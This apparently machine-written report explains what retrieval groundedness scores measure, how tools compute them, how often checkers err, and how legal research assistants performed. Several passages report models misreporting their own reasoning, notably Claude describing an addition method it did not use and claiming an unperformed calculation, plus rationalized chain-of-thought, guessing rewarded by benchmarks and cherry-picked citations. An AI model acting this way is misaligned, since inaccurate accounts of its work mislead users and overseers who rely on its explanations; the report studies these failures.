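# Retrieval-grounded explanations and what groundedness scores can confirm

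## What a groundedness score is meant to confirm

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It usually gives reasons with its answers, and these tend to read well whether or not anything supports them. One proposed remedy is the retrieval-grounded explanation, in which the model must support its reasons by citing or quoting passages that a search has just retrieved from a collection of documents. A second program then produces a groundedness score, which measures how much of the explanation those passages support.

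A groundedness score is useful, but it measures something narrower than whether reasoning is sound. Sound reasoning starts from true premises, reaches a conclusion that follows from them, and leaves out no evidence that would overturn it. The score measures none of these directly, so a high score alone does not show that the reasoning is sound.

### How a model comes to give a reason that nothing supports

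Researchers call fluent output that is false or unsupported a hallucination. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, distinguish output that contradicts its source text from output that adds something the source does not contain. Their example of an addition is a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, which the source text does not mention. The detail may well be true, but it is still unsupported. Similarly, a hallucinated justification is a stated reason that the evidence does not support, whether or not the answer is right.

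Such justifications can be easy to provoke. *Grounding*, a set of Stanford lecture slides (Datta, Mitchell and Taly, 2023), gives an example in which someone asked a model to explain why 11 + 12 = 25, which presupposed that a reason existed. The model wrote that 11 + 12 = 23 + 2 = 25, then gave a digit-by-digit addition that made no more sense.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace much of hallucination to the way developers train and grade models. Models learn patterns from text, but some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, their analysis implies that a model trained only on that text will invent answers for at least 20 percent of birthdays. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. However, most benchmarks give one point for a right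 answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. They add that retrieval reduces hallucination, but that the benchmarks still reward guessing when the search fails to yield a confident answer. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes in its review of causes that training on human ratings adds another pressure, because raters prefer responses that agree with them.

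That accounts for made-up facts. Made-up reasons have a further cause, which is that a model's explanation of an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of the AI company's model Claude. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts, so it could have missed the cosine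 calculation. The addition case is stronger evidence because the researchers could compare the method they observed with the one Claude described.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a related pattern without examining the models' internals. They gave 4,834 pairs of opposite questions to models from six developers. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and one of those answers correctly cited the hemispheres the two places are in. With the places swapped, the right answer is yes, but the model still answered no in 126 of 200 runs. This time a sample answer argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The share of pairs with inconsistent answers like these ranged from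 0.04 percent for the most consistent model to about 13 percent for the least. Arcuschin and colleagues have not ruled out that the change of wording leads the model to recall different facts, though they give reasons to doubt that this explains all the results. Either way, a person who asks only one of the two questions sees a plausible argument and has no reason to suspect a problem.

### From question to score

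The case for citations began with the observation that they make answers easier for people to check. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) described in *WebGPT* a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browsed the web and collected passages to back its answers. They argued that people find it easier to judge whether given sources support a claim, and agree more often, than when they have to judge whether the claim is true, since it may be technical, subjective or vague. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* a model named GopherCite that had to quote its evidence word for word. Human raters found its responses both plausible and supported for 80 percent of a set of factual questions and 67 percent of a set that called for explanations.

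In a typical retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a person asks a question, and the system searches a document collection and gives the model the best-matching passages, called excerpts. The search often turns the question and the passages into lists of numbers and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The model then writes an answer with its reasons and cites an excerpt for each reason.

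The last step is scoring. Groundedness is the degree to which the supplied excerpts support the claims in a text. To measure it, a scoring program splits the explanation into claims, which are single statements that can be checked separately, and a checker compares each claim with the excerpts. The checker is usually an entailment model or another language model acting as judge. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the turtle moved" entails "one animal moved". Datta and colleagues give the example of a response that says the Tesla Model X has falcon-wing doors and was the best-selling car of 2022. Only the claim about the doors passes. The simplest score is the share of claims that pass, although formulas vary.

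Datta and colleagues use a test from earlier research to decide whether evidence A supports a claim y. A human reader should be willing to affirm the sentence "According to A, y". Because of the words "according to", the reader can affirm it without believing A.

Retrieval alone does not guarantee that an explanation is grounded in reliable evidence. *Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) sorts systems by how strictly they bind output to evidence, from those that only make excerpts available, to those that encourage their use, to those that require support for what the model writes. In the loosest systems, the model may ignore the excerpts. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) points out that the excerpts may also be stale, incomplete or adversarial.

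### One patient and five questions

A fictional case shows how much can go wrong behind a good score. A patient is due for operation B and takes drug A. The patient also has a recent stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. Someone asks a medical assistant what to do about the drug, and the search returns three excerpts:

1. Drug A raises bleeding risk.
2. Operation B carries moderate bleeding risk.
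3. Patients with a recent stent should not stop drug A.

The model's explanation cites excerpt 1 for the claim that drug A raises bleeding risk and excerpt 2 for the claim that operation B carries moderate bleeding risk. Its conclusion is to stop drug A.

The excerpts fully support both cited claims, so a checker that checks only those claims will give a perfect score. A stricter checker would also treat the advice as a claim, find no excerpt that supports it, and give the explanation a lower score. Evaluations differ in how much of the output they check. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tests memory systems for AI agents, reports groundedness both for the claims in the final answer and for the whole output, including auxiliary explanations.

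Five separate questions apply to the explanation:

- Does the excerpt support the claim?
- Is the excerpt true?
- Does the conclusion follow?
- Did the explanation leave out decisive evidence?
- Did the model use the excerpt it cites?

Groundedness is about whether the retrieved text supports a claim. Both claims about bleeding pass this test. Their citations are also correct, because a citation is correct when the cited excerpt supports the claim.

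A grounded claim can still be false. Suppose the line about operation B comes from an old leaflet, and newer techniques have since made bleeding rare. The claim would be wrong but fully grounded. Menick and colleagues observed this problem with GopherCite. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, and raters marked the answer as supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, raters judged 59.3 percent of the model's answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2 percent truthful and informative. This is partly because the format requires a supporting quote, and there may be no page stating that Red Bull cannot make wings grow. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that a claim can also be true without support from the supplied sources.

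The inference in the example fails even if every excerpt is accurate. "Stop drug A" follows only if avoiding the bleeding matters more than whatever drug A is meant to prevent, and no excerpt supplies that premise. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, distinguish groundedness from validity for this reason. For example, a reasoning step that gives 1965 as the year of Einstein's death is ungrounded if the supplied text gives 1955, and invalid if the earlier steps state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that the steps are valid either. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which as many as 51.8 percent of correct answers to olympiad-level mathematics problems were reached through invalid reasoning.

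The explanation also leaves out excerpt 3, on the stent, which overturns the advice for this particular patient. A checker that goes through the stated claims one at a time will not catch the omission. The score would be the same if the search had missed excerpt 3, although the fault would then lie with retrieval. Nakano and colleagues recognized early that their training procedure gave the model an incentive to cherry-pick, because it rewarded references that human labelers found convincing. Menick and colleagues give the example of quoting a study that several other studies could not replicate, which would persuade a reader who had not heard of the failures.

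Whether the model used the excerpts it cites is the hardest of the five to settle. It may have worked from excerpts 1 and 2. Or its training text may have contained a great deal of advice to stop such drugs before surgery, and the model could have drawn "stop drug A" from that and attached the excerpts afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls the second case post-rationalization. It counts a citation as faithful only if the excerpt supports the claim and also helped cause the model to make it. The printed explanation can be identical in both cases, so reading it more carefully does not help. Some systems write the answer first and search for sources later, so their citations cannot reflect how the answer was produced. Menick and colleagues said that nothing in their own method ensured that the quotation was the reason for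 the claim.

The explanation about drug A therefore passes on support, fails on inference and omission, and leaves truth and use open. Truth, inference and omission together determine whether the reasoning is sound. Use is a separate question, because a model could reach its answer some other way and then give a sound argument for it.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Many tools report groundedness as "faithfulness". *Ragas* (2023), an automated evaluation method for RAG systems, counts an answer as faithful if its claims can be inferred from the retrieved context. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) likewise defines faithfulness as consistency with the provided source, and distinguishes it from factuality, which is agreement with real-world facts.

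Research on explaining models uses "faithfulness" in a different sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. They contrast this with plausibility, meaning how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) finds that many researchers confuse the two senses. Alansari and Luqman even use "faithfulness hallucination" for an arithmetic error, in which a model calculates 5 + 5 × 5 as 50.

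This confusion can lead readers to misinterpret scores. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), several medical RAG set-ups scored between 0.893 and 0.902 on "faithfulness", while a control run with no excerpts scored 0.978. The evaluation tool penalised claims that contradicted the supplied context, and the control run had no context to contradict. The score therefore did not establish that the context supported the claims. A reader who took "faithfulness" in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense would wrongly conclude that the model explained its own reasoning most accurately when it had no evidence to work from.

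From here on, "groundedness" means support by the excerpts, whatever a tool calls it, and "faithfulness" concerns only the process that produced the output, as in citation faithfulness. Faithfulness is much harder to assess. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that humans cannot judge it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

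### What supporters claim and what critics deny

Supporters of grounding claim that it replaces the hard question of whether an output is true with the easier one of whether a source supports it, and that it lets users trace the output back to that source. Visible links between output and evidence can also reduce blind acceptance of invented facts, according to *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025). Menick and colleagues, who built a grounded system, recommend grounding as one tool among several.

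Critics such as Wallat and colleagues argue that a correct citation does not show how the model reached its answer. *Grounded Decoding* (2026) proposes a way to push a model's output towards retrieved text, but warns against treating the method as evidence of factual reasoning inside the model. It adds that relying more heavily on excerpts makes unreliable ones more damaging. Nakano and colleagues also worried that people may come to rely too much on answers with citations, because citations make an answer look more authoritative.

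## How groundedness is scored

Most tools report the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. Ragas' documentation page *Faithfulness* gives an example in which the context describes Albert Einstein as a German-born physicist, born on 14 March 1879, and the answer says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The tool splits the answer into a claim about the country and a claim about the date. Only the country claim is supported, so the score is 0.5. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a vendor's guide, credits Ragas with popularizing this approach, and the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula.

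Even this simple fraction gives different results for the patient who takes drug A. The explanation had two factual premises, both about bleeding risk, and one conclusion, that the patient should stop drug A.

| Rule | Supported claims / claims counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count only the factual premises | 2/2 | 1.00 |
| Count the conclusion, and the checker rejects it | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| Count the conclusion, and the checker accepts it | 3/3 | 1.00 |

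A lenient checker might accept the conclusion because it is consistent with the two excerpts on bleeding, although neither excerpt entails it. A reader who sees only the score of 1.00 cannot tell whether the checker approved the advice or never evaluated it.

### What counts as a claim

The score also depends on how finely the program splits the text. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that treats each sentence as one claim and passes it only if the supplied text entails all of it. In one of its examples, an answer states in one sentence that James Cameron directed *Titanic* and in another that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. Winslet did star in it, but the second sentence fails because of the claim about Pitt. The answer scores 0.54 rather than exactly one half because the service's score only "loosely approximates" the fraction of grounded claims.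 A tool that split the second sentence in two would accept the claims about Cameron and Winslet, reject the one about Pitt, and report 2/3.

Splitting a sentence into smaller claims allows partial credit, but it can drop details that affect the verdict. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, gives the example of a sentence that says Paris was founded in the 3rd century BC and became France's capital in 987. One split keeps the century of the founding, while another keeps only that it happened BC. If an excerpt dated the founding to the first century BC, a checker would reject the precise claim and accept the vague one. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETRACER*, check whole sentences to avoid this problem and because people read in sentences.

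Some tools leave sentences out of the count. Google Cloud skips "Here is what I found", and TruLens, an evaluation library, drops greetings and other trivial sentences so that they do not dilute the score. That is sensible, but a filter that also dropped advice because it isn't a statement of fact would raise drug A's score from 2/3 to 2/2. When no claims remain, TruLens returns 0.0, whereas *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026), a scoring method for AI agents that investigate computer failures, sets the score at 0.5 because there is no ground for either confidence or suspicion.

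### Who or what gives the verdict

Human rating is the reference standard for groundedness. The "According to A, y" test comes from a rating scheme called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which Rashkin and colleagues set out in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). Raters first decide whether they can understand a statement in its context, and then whether the source supports it. Human rating is slow and expensive, so most tools use a program instead, and researchers test the program against human labels.

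One such program is an entailment model, which sorts pairs of texts into entailment, contradiction and neither. Microsoft said in 2024 that it had trained one for its Azure cloud service because developers who just asked a language model whether an answer was grounded missed too many ungrounded claims. Ragas users can replace the large language model that gives the verdicts with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small free classifier from the retrieval software company Vectara. An entailment verdict covers only how the excerpt relates to the claim. In Meshkov's example, someone asks for the capital of France and gets an answer that names Paris, then adds a sentence each on the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre. If the context supports all three claims, the answer scores 3/3, although only one of them answers the question.

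More often the checker is a general language model with a prompt that explains what counts as support. Such a judge handles paraphrase well, but its verdicts depend on how the prompt is worded. Meshkov notes that adding "be very strict" can lower the scores of correct answers as well as poor ones. To work around the weaknesses of single judges, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, had ten models rate answers for qualities including groundedness, and trained a second system to predict which of the ten would agree with human experts on a given text. Panels chosen this way tracked the human ratings better than single judges or fixed panels did.

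String matching needs no language model. If a model must quote its evidence word for word, as GopherCite did, a program can search the source for the quotation. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this for values taken from documents such as insurance claims. It looks for an exact match, then for a near match, then for the value beside a label such as "Total:". A language model may accept an invented amount that reads well, but this search will usually fail to find it. The paper's case study uses made-up figures, so it does not show how well the system works in practice. String matching also confirms only that the words are in the source, not that they support the claim. Both quotations about bleeding would match perfectly, but "stop drug A" would still be unsupported.

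A few methods report a "groundedness" score without judging whether the source supports the claim. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) computes the score from a model's attention weights, which set how strongly each word the model writes draws on each part of the input. A sentence scores high if its attention is concentrated on a particular source sentence, and low if it is spread thinly. In tests, the probability that a supported sentence outscored an unsupported one was 0.77 for a model with medical training and 0.59 for a general one, where guessing would give 0.50. This kind of score is closer to a measure of which text the model drew on than of whether that text supports the claim.

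### Similar names, different formulas

DeepEval's *Faithfulness* documents a metric that looks almost the same as the one in Ragas. It divides the number of "truthful" claims by the total number of claims, but it counts a claim as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts" in the retrieved context. By default, it does not penalize ambiguous claims. An answer therefore scores 1.0 when the retrieved context contradicts none of its claims, even if it supports none of them.

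The FAQ on the same page states the opposite, that the metric rewards only supported claims and counts a true statement as unfaithful if it is missing from the retrieved text. One user's experience fits the formal definition better. *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, a blog post by eyanpen, describes a detailed technical question about mobile networks for which the search returned only lines from tables of contents. The judge marked all 20 claims in the answer "idk", meaning that the context held nothing relevant, and the score was 1.00. With the setting that penalises ambiguous claims, the same verdicts give 0.00. The same effect explains the high score of the biomedical control run without excerpts.

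The stricter setting can also lower the score of an answer that summarizes its sources fairly. eyanpen found that the judge labeled a summary sentence "idk" when the context contained the details but not the summary itself.

Other tools use similar verdicts but count them differently. Mastra, a toolkit for building AI agents, has its judge answer yes, no or unsure, but its score is the share of supported claims, so an "unsure" adds nothing to it. Meshkov describes some tools that leave unsure claims out of the count and others that give them half a point. ax-foundry's evaluator gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for no evidence and −1 for a contradiction, then averages these scores and raises any negative average to 0. In its strict mode, "no evidence" also scores −1.

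Kamelhar's formula is more elaborate:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

G is the total weight of the grounded claims, U of the ungrounded claims, X of the contradicted claims and K of the complementary claims, which offer a valid alternative view without conflicting with the rest. A claim backed by a direct reading from a tool weighs more than one that the model inferred. The contradiction penalty, ρ, lies between 0 and 1, so a contradicted claim cannot lower the score more than an ungrounded claim of the same type. At ρ = 0, contradicted claims do not affect the score, and in Kamelhar's tests that setting raised average scores by about 0.04 to 0.06. Counting complementary claims as ungrounded had a much larger effect, reducing the number of outputs that one judge rated as grounded from 100 of 200 to 18.

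To see how far these rules diverge, suppose the explanation about drug A made four claims. The excerpts support the two about bleeding. A third claim, that the drug leaves the body within five days, appears nowhere in them. The fourth, that patients with a recent stent can stop drug A, contradicts the excerpt on stents. Given identical verdicts, the scores range from 0.75 to zero:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
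|---|---|---|
| DeepEval, default setting | (4 − 1) / 4 | 0.75 |
| Leave out claims marked "unsure" | 2 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Half a point for "unsure" | 2.5 / 4 | 0.63 |
| Kamelhar, with equal weights and ρ = 0.5 | 2 / 3.5 | 0.57 |
| Ragas, Mastra, and DeepEval with ambiguous claims penalised | 2 / 4 | 0.50 |
| ax-foundry, default setting | (1 + 1 + 0 − 1) / 4 | 0.25 |
| ax-foundry, strict mode | (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 | 0.00 |

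Some tools report something other than a share of claims. TruLens has a language model grade each sentence on a scale, then averages the grades. Strands Agents' *Faithfulness Evaluator* compares an agent's latest reply with the conversation so far and rates it on a five-level scale from "Not At All" to "Completely Yes". Microsoft uses several formats. Its *Groundedness detection* describes a fast mode that returns only "grounded" or "ungrounded" and a slower one that adds explanations. The service's output has also included the proportion of the text that is ungrounded, where 0 is the best result. *GroundednessEvaluator.cs*, part of Microsoft's code for software developers, rates groundedness from 1 to 5.

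The Azure service can also rewrite an answer to match its sources. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the model answers 5 percent, and the source gives 4.5 percent "as of July 2024". The corrected answer is "The interest rate is 4.5%". This matches the figure in the source but omits the date, so the customer can't tell that the rate is from July 2024.

All of these averages also give a dangerous error no more weight than a trivial one. Meshkov imagines a medical assistant that lists three symptoms of a heart attack correctly and then recommends seeing a therapist, when the context calls for immediate hospital admission. Three of the four statements are correct, so the answer scores 0.75 and passes a typical threshold of 0.7. He suggests that an expert would score it between 0.3 and 0.5.

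His remedy is a generalised power mean, which raises each verdict to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. With p = 1/3 the heart attack answer scores 0.75 cubed, or about 0.42. Users set how strict the score is by choosing p. On data with human ratings, the method correlated with people's judgments about as well as Ragas did (0.667 against 0.676, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the ranking), and both did better than DeepEval. The case for the power mean therefore rests on the control it gives users.

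### Citations and refusals

A groundedness score usually credits a claim if any of the supplied excerpts supports it, but a reader who follows a citation needs the cited excerpt itself to support the claim. In one of Google Cloud's examples, an answer states that *Titanic* came out in 1997 and receives a support score of 0.99. The citation on that sentence points to a passage about the ship and its sinking that gives no release date. The other passage gives the date, so the claim is grounded but its citation is incorrect.

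Two further measures catch errors of this kind. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao et al., 2023) defined them and introduced the ALCE benchmark. Citation recall is the share of statements that their cited passages, taken together, fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to a fully supported statement, either because the passage supports the statement alone or because the other cited passages don't fully support it without that one. The explanation about drug A has two correctly cited premises and an uncited conclusion, so its recall is 2/3 and its precision is 2/2. If the model swapped the two citations, both figures would fall to zero, but the groundedness score would stay the same.

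The standard groundedness measure in TruLens counts "I don't know" as grounded, so a model scores well for declining to answer even when the excerpts contain the answer. The library also offers a version that lowers the score for a refusal if the question could have been answered from the source.

Song and colleagues built this idea into Trust-Score (*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions and Learning to Refuse*, 2024). It averages scores for three things: whether the model refuses the questions that the excerpts cannot answer and answers the others, whether its answers are correct, and whether its citations support its claims. The correctness score counts only facts that the excerpts contain, so a model is not rewarded for answering from memory when the search fails or penalized for omitting facts that the search did not find.

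Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark, released in December 2024, handles evasive answers differently. Each of its 1,719 tasks asks for a long answer based on a supplied document. Language models from three companies judge the responses. They first disqualify any response that does not properly address the request, so a model cannot score well by giving short, safe replies. They then decide whether the document supports the whole response, and the benchmark averages the results across judges. At launch, the best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6 percent. In December 2025, Google DeepMind made a revised version one of four parts of a wider FACTS suite, on which the leading model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 68.8 percent. The two scores are not comparable because the suite also tests memory, web search and images.

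Whole-response grading gives much lower scores than claim-by-claim grading. If 95 percent of a model's claims have support and errors fall at random, only about 60 percent of its ten-claim responses will be fully supported (0.95 to the tenth power).

### How often checkers are wrong

Every automatic score depends on the checker's verdicts, which researchers test against human labels. A widely used collection, LLM-AggreFact, combines eleven datasets in which people judged whether a document supports a claim. One of the eleven comes from RAGTruth, a set of model-written answers based on supplied text, in which people marked the unsupported parts. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, so guessing gives 50 percent.

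Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025), in *HalluGuard*, compared 18 checkers. These are five of the stronger ones, with balanced accuracy in percent:

| Checker | All eleven datasets | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6 | 85.9 | 60.2 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 84.0 | 59.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 | 86.1 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 84.3 | 59.6 |
| HalluGuard-4B | 75.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |

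MiniCheck and HalluGuard are small models built for this task, and they score nearly as well as much larger general models. Scores depend more on the kind of text than on the checker. All five checkers do fairly well on RAGTruth but only a little better than guessing on ExpertQA, whose questions come from specialists in many fields. Because such different models score so similarly on ExpertQA, the difficulty probably lies in the material or its labels. Bergeron and colleagues ran only HalluGuard and the Qwen3 models themselves and took the other results from a public leaderboard, so the prompts differ. The general models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the strongest current ones may do better.

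Balanced accuracy combines two kinds of error that have opposite effects on a score. Chu and colleagues came closer to separating them. They took 700 human-written answers in seven fields, including medicine and finance, and had people mark every source sentence that supports or contradicts each sentence of an answer. Models then had to find and label the same links. Given instructions but no examples, GPT-4o was wrong about 11 percent of the links it labelled as support and missed 31 percent of the true support links. It missed 51 percent of contradictions, which fell to 35 percent with seven worked examples in the prompt. A larger open model, Qwen3-235B, missed 30 percent of contradictions without examples, but 21 percent of its support labels were wrong.

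These rates do not apply directly to ordinary groundedness checks, because finding every relevant sentence is harder than giving one verdict per claim. The contradictions are also mostly artificial. Chu and colleagues found only 94 in the original material, compared with 4,565 supporting links, and had people write another 3,246. Still, the results show errors in both directions. They do not cover legal citations or individual steps of an argument, which place further demands on a checker.

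Chu and colleagues also trained a model that processes the whole answer and the whole context together. On contradictions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, was 89.2, compared with 70.0 for an otherwise identical model that processed one pair of sentences at a time. Contradictions often emerge only when several sentences are read together, and checking one pair at a time cannot detect those. On support, their overall figures imply an F1 of about 75.6, slightly below GPT-4o's 77.6, so their model outperformed this general model only on contradictions.

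They then tested whether the links helped readers by asking thirty people to look for contradictions between answers and sources. Participants found 27.9 percent of the contradictions with links to whole documents, 23.4 percent when the display marked only supporting sentences, and 51.9 percent when it marked both supporting and contradicting sentences. The study is small, and the difference between 23.4 and 27.9 percent may be chance, but it provides no evidence that showing people the support for an answer helps them notice the evidence against it.

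### What a score of 0.95 can mean

With both error rates in hand, one can work backwards from a reported score to the true share of supported claims. Let g be that true share, s the share of supported claims that the checker passes, and f the share of unsupported claims that it passes by mistake. Over a large number of claims, the reported score will be close to

g × s + (1 − g) × f

which rearranges to

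g = (score − f) / (s − f)

A reported score of 0.95 from a checker with a balanced accuracy of 84 percent, about the level in the RAGTruth column, is consistent with different values of g, because that accuracy fits many combinations of s and f. A lenient checker might pass every supported claim and 32 percent of the unsupported ones, which makes g 0.63/0.68, or about 0.93. A stricter one might pass 95 percent of the supported claims and 27 percent of the unsupported ones, which makes g 1.00.

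The two cases require opposite responses. Out of 1,000 claims, each checker flags 50. The lenient checker's flags are all real problems, but it also passes about 24 unsupported claims. All 50 of the stricter checker's flags are false alarms. The reported score and the balanced accuracy are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which case applies.

The range widens as the checker gets worse:

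| Balanced accuracy | True share of supported claims behind a reported 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 84 percent (about the level on RAGTruth) | 0.93 to 1.00 |
| 77 percent (about the level across LLM-AggreFact) | 0.91 to 1.00 |
| 60 percent (about the level on ExpertQA) | 0.75 to 1.00 |

If the checker instead makes both errors at a rate of 16 percent, it will give a score of about 0.84 even when every claim in a text has support. A score of 0.95 from such a checker would suggest that its error rates on the new material differ from those on the benchmark. Confirming this requires having people label a sample of the new claims and measuring both rates on that sample.

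Checker errors also shrink the differences between systems. The reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by s − f, which is 0.68 at a balanced accuracy of 84 percent. If one system's true share of supported claims is 0.10 higher than another's, their reported scores will differ by only about 0.07.

For a single important claim, the average matters less than f, the chance that the checker passes an unsupported claim. With the lenient checker above, unsupported advice to stop drug A would pass about one time in three. Răduță and colleagues point out that a judge that catches 95 percent of unsupported answers still passes one in twenty, which adds up to thousands a month in a busy claims department. They also say that a language model judge tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. If so, f will be highest for the most plausible-sounding errors, and a benchmark average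 will understate the risk for those claims.

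## Legal and medical assistants with and without retrieval

The natural test of whether retrieval reduces unsupported statements is to compare a system that searches with one that does not. The biomedical control run scored 0.978 without any excerpts, so a groundedness score alone is not enough for this comparison. Researchers therefore measure whether the answer is true, whether its sources exist and support it, or whether it matches a known answer, which they can do with or without retrieval.

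These measures capture different benefits. Retrieval could lead a model to invent fewer sources, make fewer unsupported claims, or reason better, and a test that shows one of these improvements may provide no evidence of the others.

### Commercial legal research tools in 2024

Researchers tested legal assistants early because vendors had made strong claims about them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three products from the two companies in spring 2024. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research search cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers. For comparison, the researchers put the same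 questions to GPT-4 without retrieval.

The researchers registered their 202 questions publicly before the test, so they could not later pick only those that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise reach solar panels.

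The researchers graded the answers by hand, first for correctness and then, for correct answers, by their citations. A correct answer was "grounded" if its key claims cited valid authority, "ungrounded" if they cited nothing, and "misgrounded" if they cited a source that did not support them or did not apply. For example, an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct but misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Incorrect and misgrounded answers counted as hallucinated, while refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete. Another grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original verdict on 85.4 percent of 48 sampled answers.

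| Product | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | about 17 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 percent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a guide for lawyers. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all did better, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely by not giving complete answers. Without the incomplete answers, the hallucination rate rises to about 21 percent for Lexis+ AI, 44 percent for Westlaw and 46 percent for Ask Practical Law AI. Magesh and colleagues found that when Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, both Thomson Reuters products, did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

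It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from retrieval. The products also differed from plain GPT-4 in their instructions and other engineering, and the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have raised its error rate. Westlaw's tool offers the closest comparison because it appears to run on GPT-4. It hallucinated on 33 percent of questions, 10 percentage points fewer than GPT-4 alone, but it also left more questions without a complete answer.

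### Real cases that do not support the answer

Magesh and colleagues define "grounded" more strictly than this report does. They required the cited source to be governing law, whereas a groundedness score measures only whether the excerpt supports the claim. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about when the "undue burden" standard applies in abortion cases. It described the standard as current law and cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. However, the passage it relied on described *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. A checker that saw only that passage might well have passed the claim.

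Other answers misread the case they cited. Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.* as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned it. Westlaw's tool stated that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. A lawyer who looks up an invented case will find nothing, but must read a misdescribed case closely to find the error. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable.

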